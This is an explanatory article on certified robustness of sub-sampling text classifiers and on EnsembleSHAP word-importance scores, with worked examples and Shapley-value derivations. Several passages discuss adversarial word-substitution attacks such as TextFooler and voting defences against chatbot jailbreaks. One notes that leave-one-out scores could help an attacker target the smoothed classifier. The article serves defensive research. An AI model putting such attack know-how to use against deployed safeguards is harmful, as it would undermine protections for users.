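# Word importance for text classifiers that vote over randomly sub-sampled inputs

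## What is a text classifier that votes over sub-sampled inputs?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most current classifiers are neural networks that read the whole text at once, and small edits can fool them. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, give an example in which a sentiment model built on the language model BERT labels "A worthwhile way to spend two hours" positive, but labels it negative when "expend" replaces "spend".

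A text classifier that votes over sub-sampled inputs makes many copies of the text, blanks out a random selection of words in each, labels every copy separately and returns the most common label. This is a defence against attackers who change one or two words, because the changes can affect only the copies that keep those words. When few enough copies are affected, the majority label provably stays the same. The votes can also help explain the label. If copies that contain the word "great" are labelled positive far more often than copies that lack it, then "great" probably contributed to the label. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) uses this observation to give every word an importance score.

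### The base model, the draw and the vote

A sub-sample of a d-word text is a copy that keeps k of the words and masks or removes the rest. Every choice of k words is equally likely, so each has probability 1/C(d,k), where C(d,k) = d!/(k!(d−k)!) is the number of choices. The keep rate is k/d, and the dropping rate ρ is 1 − k/d. The base model is the ordinary classifier that labels each sub-sample.

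For any label c, let p_c be the probability that the base model returns c on a random sub-sample. The smoothed classifier, or ensemble, returns the label with the largest p_c. That largest probability is the vote share, P.

A text of five words is small enough to work through by hand: "great acting but dull story", with k = 2. Suppose the base model follows a crude rule and returns "negative" only when "dull" is present and "great" is absent. There are ten ways to keep two words out of five:

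| Words kept | Label from the base model |
|---|---|
| great, acting | positive |
| great, but | positive |
| great, dull | positive |
| great, story | positive |
| acting, but | positive |
| acting, dull | negative |
| acting, story | positive |
| but, dull | negative |
| but, story | positive |
| dull, story | negative |

Seven of the ten pairs are labeled positive, so the smoothed classifier returns "positive" with P = 0.7. Three of those seven pairs contain no opinion word ("acting, but", for instance) and are labeled positive only because the rule has to return a label.

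A real text has too many sub-samples to list. If the classifier keeps 23 words of a 231-word film review, there are roughly 3 × 10^31 possible sub-samples. So the classifier draws N sub-samples at random, counts the number n_c that receive label c, and uses n_c/N as its estimate of p_c. Zeng and colleagues drew 1,000 sub-samples to choose the label and 5,000 to compute the guarantee. The estimate has sampling error, which a guarantee must account for with confidence bounds.

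The base model also has to classify text with words missing. The usual solution is to train it on copies masked at the same rate as at prediction time. *MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) instead uses a language model to fill the gaps before passing each copy to an ordinary classifier. The voting procedure needs only the base model's labels, not access to its internals.

Some systems delete each word independently with probability p_del instead of keeping a fixed number of words. The copies can be just as short on average, but their lengths vary. With five words and p_del = 0.6, the average number kept is two, yet only about 35% of copies keep exactly two words and about 8% are empty. Formulas that rely on every copy holding exactly k words therefore do not carry over unchanged. The choice between fixed and random length also tends to go together with the choice between masking and deleting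 words. A masked copy still shows how long the text was and where words are missing, which can't be seen once words are deleted and the gaps close up.

### Why a clear majority survives a few changed words

Suppose an attacker replaces T of the d words and leaves the length alone. Any sub-sample that keeps none of the replaced positions is identical before and after the attack, so the base model gives it the same label. Only sub-samples that keep at least one replaced word can change, and their share of the total is

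q_T = 1 − C(d−T, k) / C(d, k).

No label can therefore gain or lose more than q_T of the vote. In the worst case, the leading label loses q_T and the runner-up gains q_T, which closes the gap between them by 2q_T. If the original gap was larger than 2q_T, replacing T words cannot change the result, whatever the new words are. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, proved this for images, with pixels in place of words. The proof assumes nothing about the base model. Researchers call such a guarantee a certificate, and they call the largest T it covers the certified radius.

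The five-word review has no certificate even for T = 1. One word appears in four of the ten pairs, so q_1 = 0.4, and the gap of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 is well below 0.8. Changing one word is enough to flip the label. If "great" is replaced with a second "dull", all four pairs that held "great" turn from positive to negative, and the positive share drops to 0.3. This shift of 0.4 equals q_1, so the bound is tight here.

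Longer texts with a low keep rate can be protected against more replacements. If the classifier keeps ten of 100 words, q_1 is 0.1 and q_5 is about 0.42, so a gap above 0.83 protects against any five replacements. With two labels, that means P above roughly 0.92. Six replacements need a gap of 0.96, and seven need a gap larger than 1, which is impossible. Since q_1 is the keep rate, a classifier that keeps half of the words or more cannot be certified against a single replacement by this argument, even when the vote is unanimous.

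A useful guarantee therefore requires the base model to work from a small fraction of the text, which lowers accuracy. How much it falls depends on the task. Zeng and colleagues imagine a review made of neutral words and the single positive word "love". Once more than half the words are masked, most copies no longer contain the only word that determines the label. On SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, their method's accuracy was 92.4% with 30% of words masked, 83.3% with 70% masked, and 49.6% with 90% masked, which is no better than guessing between two labels. On the news-topic dataset AG News, accuracy was still 91.1% with 90% masked, presumably because many different words in a news item indicate its topic.

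### From decision forests to current systems

Combining predictions from random subsets of the input is older than its use in security. Ho (1998), in *The random subspace method for constructing decision forests*, built many decision trees, each on a pseudorandom selection of the input features, and combined them into one classifier to improve accuracy on unseen data. Each tree in her forest is a separate model that uses its own selection of features, whereas the smoothed classifiers described here run one model on many random selections, drawn afresh for each input. Both are nonetheless called the "random subspace method".

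Levine and Feizi introduced the method's use in security. They kept 45 of the 784 pixels in each image of a handwritten digit, marked the rest as missing, and classified about 97% of test images correctly. For the median image, the method guaranteed that changing up to eight pixels would not change the prediction. When they kept only five pixels, accuracy fell to about 32%.

RanMASK applied the scheme to text, first in a preprint by Zeng, Zheng and colleagues (2021) and then in the 2023 journal article. Earlier certified defences for text required the defender to know which synonyms the attacker might use. RanMASK does not, so a replaced word can be a synonym, a misspelling or anything else. It also lost less accuracy under real attacks. On AG News, TextFooler, an attack program that swaps words for near-synonyms, cut the accuracy of an ordinary classifier from 93.9% to 15.8%, and that of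 RanMASK with 90% of words masked from 91.2% to 55.1%.

Its certified figures call for more caution. Zeng and colleagues report a median certified radius of five words on AG News at 90% masking, and of one word at 40%. To get larger radii, they multiply q_T by a factor β, which is the share of the sub-samples touched by the attack that originally voted for the label. The inequality is correct when β refers to the words the attacker changes. In their experiments, however, they approximate β by the overall vote share, because the two are nearly equal when the changed positions are random. This justification doesn't cover attackers who choose which words to change. In the five-word review, an attack on "great" has β = 1, because all four pairs with that word are positive, but the approximation gives 0.7.

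Even the paper's own condition rules out the one-word radius at 40% masking. A changed word survives in about 60% of the copies, so the condition requires 0.4 × P to exceed 0.5, which is impossible because P is at most 1. The cause is probably an off-by-one error. The published procedure raises the number of changed words until the condition fails, then returns that number instead of the one before it. If the experiments followed the procedure as printed, every radius in those tables is one word too high.

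Certificates of this kind cover only word replacements, because the proof compares texts position by position. They do not cover an attacker who inserts even one word. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) handles insertions by deleting words instead of masking them, each independently with probability p_del. Two texts that differ by an insertion can then shrink to the same shorter text, which gives the proof the overlap it needs. The certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and replacements up to a total of r, provided the gap is at least 2(1 − p_del^r). This is the same condition as before, with q_T replaced by 1 − p_del^r, the chance that at least one of r given words survives.

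Their tables, from August 2024, show how much the protection lowers accuracy. The reviews in the IMDB film dataset average 231 words, and an ordinary classifier labelled 93.47% of them correctly. With each word deleted with probability 0.9, the smoothed classifier got 88.26% right and had a median certified radius of two edits. Accuracy therefore fell by about five percentage points in exchange for a guarantee against any two edits on the typical review. RanMASK at the same rate reached 86.87% and the same median radius, but its radius counts only replacements. Accuracy fell more on sentiment than on the other four tasks tested. On a spam dataset with texts of similar length, deletion at 90% lowered accuracy only from 98.02% to 97.81%, and the median radius was six edits, the most that the formula allows at that rate.

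Those differences suggest that using one deletion rate for all texts is wasteful. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) sets the rate according to the length of the text, since longer texts tolerate more deletion. This complicates the proof, because an attacker who inserts a word changes the length and therefore the deletion rate, so the certificate has to compare votes taken at two different rates. *AdaptDel* reports gains of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median number of distinct texts that a certificate covers, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the CERT-ED tables, each extra edit of radius multiplies the number of covered texts by about ten million, so a gain of 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only roughly four more edits.

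Fixed-size masking is also still in use. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to search engines, where the attacker edits a document to raise its ranking and the base model judges which of two documents fits a query better. They claim to certify more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to as much as 30% of a document's content. However, their bound contains an extra factor of 1/C(d,k) that the proof does not justify. For the five-word review, the bound would limit the effect of changing one word to 0.04, but replacing "great" moves the vote by 0.4. The certified figures therefore remain unproven until someone repairs the bound.

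Other recent systems use voting to protect chatbots against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model to produce harmful content. Wang and Jia describe these defences as running many perturbed versions of the prompt through the language model, labelling each response "harmful" or "non-harmful" by checking for keywords, and accepting or rejecting the prompt based on the combined result. They treat these defences and film review classifiers as cases of one framework, which draws k of the d features uniformly at random.

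### What a word-importance score is for

A certificate gives the number of changes that a label can withstand, but it doesn't show which words produced the label, which users often need to know. Someone whose prompt a filter has rejected will want to find the phrase responsible. If an attacker gets past the defence by making more changes than the certificate covers, an analyst will want to find the planted words. A word-importance score helps in both cases by assigning each word a number for its contribution to the predicted label, so the user can look for the words with the highest numbers. The general term for this is feature attribution.

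"Contribution" needs a definition, because words act together. In the five-word review "great" makes no difference to a copy that lacks "dull", and all the difference to one that contains it. The most common answer comes from cooperative game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide credit among players. Let D be the set of players, here the d words, and let v(S) be the payoff when only the players in S take part. For a classifier, v(S) is usually the probability of the predicted label when only the words in S are present. The Shapley value of word i is

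φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of words that does not include i, and |S| is the number of words in S.

The second bracket is the change in payoff when word i joins the words already in S. The first bracket is a weight. The words can be added to an empty text one at a time in d! orders, and in |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of these the words before i are exactly those in S. The weight is this fraction of the orders, so the Shapley value is the average change in payoff from adding word i, taken over all orders.

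A text containing only the words "great" and "dull" is enough to show how the Shapley value works. Suppose the crude rule classifies the text directly, without voting, and let v be 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". The rule labels the empty text positive, so the payoff starts at 1. If "great" is added first, neither word changes the payoff. If "dull" is added first, it lowers the payoff to 0, and "great" then raises it back to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives "great" a Shapley value of +½ and "dull" a value of −½. These values sum to zero, which is the payoff of the full text minus that of the empty text. Shapley values add up to this difference in every game, and the measure is popular partly because its scores therefore account for the whole change in the output.

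The formula is hard to compute because it needs v for every subset of the words, and d words have 2^d subsets. Five words have 32 subsets, and a 231-word review has about 3 × 10^69. Methods that approximate Shapley values evaluate only a sample of the subsets, often a thousand or more. Each evaluation takes one run of the model for an ordinary classifier, but a smoothed classifier needs a complete vote, which takes N runs of the base model. With N = 1,000, a thousand evaluations take a million runs to explain the label of a single text.

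## How is a word's importance computed from the votes?

One explanation can take more than a million classifier runs. The total is M × N, where M is the number of altered copies of the text that the explanation method evaluates and N is the number of runs per copy, and Wang and Jia note that both can exceed 1,000. LIME, a widely used method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, deletes random words from many copies of a text, records the classifier's output for each copy, fits a linear model to the results and uses the model's coefficients as the word scores. LIME's default for text is M = 5,000, which *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) also uses. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) warns that too small an M leaves too little data to fit the linear model well.

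Long texts can need more copies. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) applied LIME to pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With 5,000 copies, the explanations changed from one LIME run to the next. Stable explanations took about 50,000 copies, which raised the computing time per report from a few seconds to a few minutes. If each copy required a vote over 1,000 sub-samples, one report would take 50 million classifier runs.

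Voting takes a lot of compute even without an explanation. *RRISE* (2026) cites an image classifier that was smoothed with random noise instead of masking and used up to 100,000 votes per image to compute its guarantees. Certifying 50,000 images took more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or over 100 seconds per image. An explanation that repeated such a vote 1,000 times would take about 30 hours per image.

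The product M × N assumes a full vote for every altered copy, but a method that needs only the vote share, not the winning label, could take a single vote per copy. One vote is an unbiased but noisy estimate of the share, so the method would need more copies to average out the noise. These runs would still be in addition to the votes that produced the label.

EnsembleSHAP needs no new runs because the classifier, in producing its label, has already labelled N copies of the text with known words missing. This is much the same data that LIME collects.

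### Splitting each vote among its words

EnsembleSHAP starts from a rule for sharing credit. Each sub-sample that receives the predicted label ŷ counts as one vote, and the k words in it share that vote equally, at 1/k each. Words outside the sub-sample get nothing from it. Sub-samples with any other label add nothing to any word's score. The score of word i is its average share over all possible sub-samples:

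α_i = (1/k) × Pr(the sub-sample contains word i and the base model returns ŷ).

This simplifies because every word has the same chance of being in a sub-sample, k/d. The probability in the formula is therefore (k/d) × A_i, where A_i, the inclusion share, is the fraction of sub-samples containing word i that receive ŷ. The k cancels, which leaves

α_i = A_i / d.

So the equal split amounts to ranking words by how often the predicted label comes up when the word is present. In the five-word review "great acting but dull story", with two words kept, each positive pair gives half a vote to each of its words:

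| Word | Pairs that contain it | Positive pairs among them | A_i | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| acting | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| but | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| story | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| dull | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

"Great" collects four half-votes, and 2 divided by the ten possible pairs is 0.20. "Dull" collects one half-vote, from the pair "great, dull".

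The five scores sum to 0.7, the vote share P. The scores sum to P for any text because each vote for the label is split into k shares of 1/k. Wang and Jia call this property local accuracy, a term they take from work on Shapley values.

The split is imprecise for any single sub-sample. The crude rule labels "great, dull" positive only because "great" is there, yet "dull" gets half the credit. The base model returns one label for the whole pair, so that vote alone can't show which word mattered. The other pairs show the difference, because the rule labels every pair with "great" positive and the other three pairs with "dull" negative.

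### From votes to a ranking

In practice the algorithm starts from a table with one row for each of the N sub-samples, showing which words it kept and which label it received:

1. Count the votes for each label and take the most common label as ŷ.
2. For each word i, count the sub-samples that contain it. Call this number N_i.
3. Among those, count the sub-samples with label ŷ. Call this number n_i.
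4. Compute the score n_i / (d × N_i).
5. Sort the words by score and report as many from the top as the user wants.

No step calls the base model. For a 231-word review with 1,000 sub-samples and a keep rate of 20%, each row holds about 46 words, so step 2 takes about 46,000 additions and step 3 takes no more than that. The classifier must store which words each sub-sample kept, a record it could otherwise discard after the vote, and this takes about 29 kilobytes for this review.

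### Correcting for how often each word appears

Step 4 could follow the definition more directly by counting the winning sub-samples that contain the word and dividing by k × N. This gives the raw estimate, n_i / (kN), whereas step 4 uses the normalised one. The two approach the same value as N grows, because N_i / N approaches its expected value, k/d. With few sub-samples they can differ a lot, because chance puts some words in more sub-samples than others, which raises those words' raw estimates.

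Suppose the classifier randomly draws ten pairs of words from the five-word review. Three pairs contain "great", once each with "acting", "but" and "story". Another three contain "dull", once with each of the same words. The other four are "acting" with "but" twice and "acting" with "story" twice. Seven of the ten pairs are positive.

| Word | Appearances, N_i | Positive, n_i | Raw score | Normalised score |
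|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| acting | 6 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| but | 4 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| story | 4 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| dull | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The raw estimate ranks "acting" first, only because it appeared twice as often as "great". The normalised estimate restores "great" to first place. Both estimates are wrong for "dull", whose true score is 0.05, because the only pair that would have added to its score was never sampled. Normalising can't correct this kind of sampling error.

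The correction also makes local accuracy only approximate for the scores that a user sees. The raw scores, as Wang and Jia define them, sum to exactly 0.70, the share of positive votes in the sample, whereas the normalised scores sum to about 0.67.

Dividing by each feature's own count predates EnsembleSHAP. *Ensembles of Random SHAPs* (2021) computed Shapley values within many small random sets of features, then combined each feature's values using the number of sets that had included it. That method needs new model queries for each set, whereas EnsembleSHAP applies the count to existing votes.

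The correction matters more when N is smaller. With 200 sub-samples and a keep rate of 20%, a word appears 40 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.7. The raw scores of two equally important words can easily differ by 20% from this variation alone. With 1,000 sub-samples, the average is 200 appearances and the standard deviation is about 12.6, so the relative imbalance is less than half as large.

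Wang and Jia tested the correction at N = 200, on texts that TextFooler had altered to change the label. They deleted the top-ranked 20% of words and counted how often the label changed again. Normalising raised this rate from 0.82 to 0.87 on SST-2, from 0.95 to 0.99 on IMDB and from 0.92 to 0.96 on AG News. If this test used 200 texts per dataset, as their experiments on these datasets generally do, the gains amount to eight or ten texts each. They give no margin of error, but the gain appears on all three datasets and there is an arithmetic reason to expect it.

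In the main test on attacked texts, which used 1,000 sub-samples, the normalised scores reached 0.88, 1.00 and 0.97. If the two tests are comparable, normalising with 200 sub-samples gives most of the improvement that would come from using five times as many.

The test is weaker evidence about ordinary texts. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the votes on these texts were probably close to even, and the correction should help more when the vote is lopsided. At N = 200 and a keep rate of 20%, a word whose sub-samples receive the label 90% of the time has a typical error of about 15% in its raw score and about 5% in its normalised score. For a word whose sub-samples receive the label half the time, the errors are about 21% and 16%. The smaller error may not improve the ranking, however, because a lopsided vote also leaves smaller differences between words to detect.

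### Reading the scores

Every score lies between 0 and 1/d, so a word that counts against the label can only get a low score, not a negative one. In the five-word review, "dull" is the only word that makes the rule return "negative", but its score is still +0.05.

A score is low or high relative to the average score, P/d, which is 0.14 here. A word scores above the average when the sub-samples that contain it receive the label more often than sub-samples in general do. "Dull" is far below the average, and "great" is well above it. The three neutral words, at 0.15, are slightly above it because a pair that contains "but", for example, has only one place left for "dull".

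The scores are not percentages of credit, because neutral words receive a share too. "But" has no effect on the rule, yet its score is 21% of the total, compared with 29% for "great". Wang and Jia drop the requirement, which Shapley values meet, that a word with no effect should score zero. They argue that users often care more about how words compare than about the absolute numbers.

Running steps 2 to 4 for the losing label makes the opposing evidence easier to see. For "negative", "dull" scores 0.15, the three neutral words score 0.05 each and "great" scores 0, which add up to the negative vote share of 0.3. With two labels, this ranking is the original in reverse, because each word's two scores add up to 1/d, but with more labels the user also learns which words favour which rival label.

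Dividing by d makes scores hard to compare between texts. In a 231-word review, the highest score a word can get is 0.0043, about a fiftieth of what "great" scores in the five-word review. The inclusion share A_i doesn't have this problem, and it ranks the words within any one text in the same order.

If every sub-sample receives the same label, A_i is 1 for every word, so the scores cannot rank the words. If the vote is nearly unanimous, the scores have little room to differ. Suppose the keep rate is 20% and P is 0.95. Even if all the dissenting sub-samples contained the same word, they would make up only a quarter of the sub-samples containing that word, so no A_i can be lower than 0.75. At a given keep rate, the scores therefore vary least for the texts with the strongest certificates. This is a reasonable description of the vote, because many different subsets of words in such a text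 are enough to produce the label, but it is less helpful to a user who wants to know which words they were.

### What the explanation costs

In Wang and Jia's tests, computing word importance added 0.02 seconds per text on SST-2 and AG News and 0.03 seconds on IMDB. By comparison, LIME at its default setting would need five million runs of the base model to explain one answer from a smoothed classifier that takes 1,000 votes per answer.

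Those 0.02 to 0.03 seconds do not include the time needed to collect the votes. Someone who runs an ordinary classifier, with no voting, would first have to run it on N sub-samples. With N = 1,000, that is about as many runs as approximating Shapley values often takes on an ordinary classifier, and the scores would describe a vote that the user never relied on. The method therefore saves time only for users who already run the voting classifier for its robustness.

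A system that also computes a certificate has more votes to reuse. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 sub-samples to choose the label and 4,000 more for the certificate, so an explanation could in principle use all 5,000. But their copies vary in length, so there is no fixed k to divide each vote by. The ratio n_i/N_i still measures how often the label comes up when a word is present, but dividing it by d gives scores that sum to the vote share only if the copies that receive the label have the same average length as all the copies.

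Voting takes the most computation in defences against jailbreaks, because a language model has to generate a response for every vote. For two newer attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo, one of which produces prompts averaging 372 words, Wang and Jia reduced N to 200 and scored ten-word segments instead of single words. At their keep rate of 20%, a feature appears in about 40 sub-samples, whether it is a word or a segment. For a 372-word prompt, grouping the words leaves about 37 scores to compare instead of 372, and a missing segment is more likely to change the response than a missing word. However, the user learns only which ten-word segment mattered and has to look inside it for the phrase responsible.

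## How do the scores relate to Shapley values and to leaving a word out?

Wang and Jia prove that, for one particular game, EnsembleSHAP scores rank the words of a text in the same order as their Shapley values. The choice of game matters because a Shapley value depends on the payoff of every set of words, including sets much shorter than the text.

### The game

The players are the d words. The payoff v(S) of a set S is the vote share that the predicted label ŷ would get if the classifier drew its k words from S alone. For the whole text, v equals P. If "great" is removed from the five-word review "great acting but dull story", six pairs of words remain and the classifier labels three of them positive, so v is 0.5.

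A set with fewer than k words is too small to draw k words from, so Wang and Jia give it a payoff of 1/C, where C is the number of labels, as if the base model guessed at random. In the five-word review, with k = 2 and two labels, the empty text and each single word therefore have a payoff of 0.5.

Local accuracy, the property that the scores sum to P, doesn't depend on the game. Symmetry does: if two words i and j contribute equally to every set, they must get equal scores. The proof uses the exclusion share B_i, the fraction of sub-samples lacking word i that receive ŷ. This is also the payoff of the text without word i. If the two words contribute equally to every set, the text without i has the same payoff as the text without j, so B_i = B_j. The vote share is a weighted average of the two kinds of sub-sample,

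P = (k/d) × A_i + (1 − k/d) × B_i,

and P is the same for both words, so A_i = A_j as well.

The third property, order consistency, means that word i scores at least as high as word j if and only if word i's Shapley value is at least as high as word j's. Wang and Jia prove it by comparing the effects of the two words at each set size separately.

### The exact Shapley value

Their proof supports a stronger result, which they do not state. It gives the Shapley value itself, as a simple function of A_i.

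Take a set S of m words that lacks word i, where m is at least k, and add word i. Of all the possible draws from the enlarged set, a share k/(m+1) contain word i, and the rest are the same draws as before. The payoff therefore changes by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = k/(m+1) × [a_i(S) − v(S)],

where a_i(S) is the share of the new draws that receive ŷ. Now average over every S of size m. Each sub-sample that contains word i appears equally often among the new draws, so a_i(S) averages to A_i. By the same reasoning, v(S) averages to B_i. Adding word i to m other words thus changes the payoff on average by

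k/(m+1) × (A_i − B_i).

We can check the formula with the word "but". The review has six pairs of other words. Adding "but" raises the payoff by 1/3 for "acting, dull" and "dull, story", lowers it by 1/3 for "great, dull", and doesn't change it for the other three pairs. The average change is 1/18, which matches the formula's result of 2/3 × (3/4 − 2/3) = 1/18.

The payoff is 1/C for any set of fewer than k words, so it doesn't change when word i joins fewer than k − 1 others. When word i joins exactly k − 1 others, the payoff goes from 1/C to the label of a single sub-sample, an average change of A_i − 1/C.

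The Shapley value is the plain average of these effects over the d possible sizes, from 0 to d − 1. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) describes this equal weighting of sizes for the case where the players are training examples. Adding up the terms gives

Shapley_i = (1/d) × [A_i − 1/C + k(H_d − H_k)(A_i − B_i)],

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the n-th harmonic number. The weighted average above implies that A_i − B_i = d(A_i − P)/(d − k), which removes B_i:

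Shapley_i = (1/d) × [(1 + λ)A_i − λP − 1/C], with λ = kd(H_d − H_k)/(d − k).

Within one text, A_i is the only term that differs between words, and its coefficient is positive. The Shapley value is therefore an increasing linear function of A_i, which implies order consistency.

In the five-word review, λ is 2.611. The Shapley values are 0.257 for "great", −0.285 for "dull" and 0.076 for each of the other three words. They sum to 0.2, the payoff of the full text (0.7) minus that of the empty text (0.5).

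The formula needs only A_i and P, which can be estimated from the existing votes, so there is no need to evaluate every subset of the words. This shortcut works because the payoffs of all the larger sets are averages of the same C(d,k) labels. It doesn't extend to ordinary classifiers, whose output on one set of words can be unrelated to their output on another.

Rearranging the formula makes it easier to compare with EnsembleSHAP:

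Shapley_i = (1/d) × [(P − 1/C) + (1 + λ)(A_i − P)]

EnsembleSHAP_i = (1/d) × [P + (A_i − P)]

EnsembleSHAP scores and Shapley values both start with an equal share of a total for every word, then adjust it according to how far the word's inclusion share is from the average. The Shapley adjustment is larger by a factor of 1 + λ, which is 3.6 in the five-word review and about 93 for a 231-word review with 46 words kept. In long texts, EnsembleSHAP scores therefore consist mostly of the equal share and differ only slightly between words, whereas the Shapley values of the same words can differ widely and be positive or negative.

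### Leaving one word out

A simpler way to measure a word's importance is to remove it and see how much the vote changes. Doing this directly for a 231-word review would take 231 new votes, but the existing votes already contain the answer. A random sub-sample that happens to lack word i is a random draw of k words from the rest of the text, so the vote share without word i is B_i. Leaving the word out lowers the vote share by

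P − B_i = k/(d − k) × (A_i − P).

In the five-word review this is 0.2 for "great", −0.3 for "dull" and 0.033 for each of the others. A user can read these numbers directly as changes in the positive share. For example, removing "great" would lower the share from 70% to 50%, a tie. The calculation assumes that the classifier still keeps k words after the removal and that the removed word can't be one of them. Defining removal differently gives different numbers.

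Leaving out one word can't change the vote by more than the keep rate k/d, which is also the certificate's limit for replacing one word. In the 231-word review, with P = 0.8, leaving out a word with an inclusion share of 1 changes the vote by only about five percentage points. The effects sum to zero across any text's words because the inclusion shares average exactly P.

On an ordinary classifier, leaving one word out can miss words that matter. Suppose a text contains "great", "superb" and three neutral words, and the classifier returns "positive" if either opinion word is present. Removing "great" changes nothing because "superb" is still there, and the same holds in reverse. Both words therefore score zero, although their Shapley values are ½ each. The smoothed classifier with k = 2 avoids this problem because it votes over pairs of words, and many pairs contain only one of the two opinion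 words. Removing "great" lowers the positive share from 0.7 to 0.5. Random sub-sampling already averages over the other words, which is what people usually use Shapley values for.

The leave-one-out values, which need no extra runs, could also help an attacker. TextFooler chooses which words to replace by leaving out one word at a time. Wang and Jia thought this would take too much computation on the smoothed classifier, so they ranked the words using the base model and assumed that the same words would matter to the vote. An attacker with a copy of the system could instead rank the words from the N runs of a single vote. Wang and Jia's attack may therefore be weaker than one that targets the smoothed classifier directly.

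The same votes can be used to measure the effect of leaving out several words together. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) covers the general case by treating a group of players as a single player. When "great" and "dull" are both left out, all three remaining pairs are positive, so the positive share rises by 0.3. The two words' separate effects add up to a rise of only 0.1. But the share of sub-samples that lack the whole group falls quickly as the group grows. With 46 of 231 words kept, about 64% of sub-samples lack both of two given words, 10% lack all of a given ten, and roughly one in 100,000 lacks all of a given 46. Testing the removal of a fifth of the words therefore requires new runs.

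### One ranking from many weightings

Shapley values and leave-one-out effects are both semivalues, a family of values from game theory. *Comparison games and ranking of players* (Bubboloni and Moretti, 2026) defines a semivalue as a weighted average of the changes in payoff when a player joins each set of other players, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. The Shapley value gives each size the same total weight. Leaving one word out puts all the weight on size d − 1. The Banzhaf value, another common choice, gives every set the same weight, so medium sizes get the most total weight because they have the most sets.

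EnsembleSHAP belongs to the same family. Putting all the weight on size k − 1 gives the semivalue A_i − 1/C, which is d times the EnsembleSHAP score, minus a constant. So EnsembleSHAP measures a word's effect when it joins k − 1 other words, just enough to make a draw possible, while leave-one-out measures its effect when it joins all the other words in the text.

| Word | EnsembleSHAP | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
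|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.20 | 0.257 | 0.325 | 0.200 |
| acting, but, story (each) | 0.15 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.033 |
| dull | 0.05 | −0.285 | −0.363 | −0.300 |
| Sum over the five words | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Every semivalue that gives some weight to sets of k − 1 or more words ranks the words in this order, because a word's average effect at each of those sizes rises with A_i. The scores from these semivalues differ only in their sum and spacing. As *Seeing Through Distractions* notes, the Shapley value is the only semivalue whose scores always add up to the gain from the empty set to the full set, which is 0.2 here.

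In other games, different semivalues can rank the players differently. Bubboloni and Moretti show that ranking players by a semivalue gives the same order as ranking them by a suitable weighted average of the payoffs of the sets that contain them. The inclusion share is such an average, taken only over sets of size k. For the smoothed classifier, this average is enough to determine the order, because the payoffs of all larger sets are computed from the payoffs of the size-k sets.

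The agreement is exact only when the votes cover every sub-sample. In the earlier sample of ten pairs from the review, "great" had the highest estimated inclusion share, at 1.00, followed by "acting" at 0.83. Estimating each B_i directly from the pairs that lack word i reverses the order. Leaving out "acting" lowers the vote by 0.20, while leaving out "great" lowers it by 0.13. The order changes because "acting" appeared in twice as many pairs. A program that shows several measures can keep them consistent by computing them all from the estimated A_i and P, although this does not make them more accurate.

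### The axioms that EnsembleSHAP drops

Shapley values are usually justified by four axioms. Efficiency means that the values add up to the total payoff, and symmetry means that interchangeable players get equal values. Linearity means that when two games are added together, each player's values add too. The null player axiom gives zero to a player who never changes the payoff. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) recounts Shapley's result that only his value satisfies all four.

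Wang and Jia keep local accuracy and symmetry, but replace linearity and the null player axiom, which they call "dummy", with order consistency. Local accuracy isn't quite the same as efficiency in their game, because EnsembleSHAP scores sum to P and Shapley values sum to P − 1/C. They omit linearity because they consider it hard to apply to this kind of classifier. For a fixed label, however, the scores are linear in the votes. If half the votes came from one base model and half from another, each word's score would be the average of its two separate scores. The difficulty can arise when the combined vote returns a different label from either model alone. The case for Shapley values also doesn't depend on linearity. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves that they are unique using a different set of properties, with a form of consistency in place of linearity.

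Dropping the null player axiom has no effect in this game because no word is ever a null player. When any word joins k − 1 others, the payoff changes from 1/C to either 0 or 1. The axiom therefore can't keep irrelevant words at zero, and even the exact Shapley value gives 0.076 to "but", a word that the crude rule does not use.

The four axioms also don't determine which of the two measures to use here. Suppose sets with fewer than k words had a payoff of 0 instead of 1/C. Both measures would then sum to P and satisfy all four axioms for any fixed label, yet EnsembleSHAP would give "great" a score of 0.20, while its Shapley value would be 0.357. This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which concerns methods that must satisfy the axioms for every possible game. Sub-sampling produces only a small subset of those games, and more than one method satisfies the axioms on that subset.

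### Why words that the model ignores still score

Of the 0.076 that "but" receives, 0.05 comes from the 1/C rule, because pairs with "but" are positive 75% of the time, compared with the 50% assumed for sets that are too small. The other 0.026 comes from crowding out. Every sub-sample keeps exactly k words, so one that contains "but" has room for one fewer of the other words. Among "acting, dull, story", one of the three pairs is positive. Adding "but" raises this to three of six, even though "but" plays no part in the classification rule, because "dull" now appears in a smaller share of the pairs.

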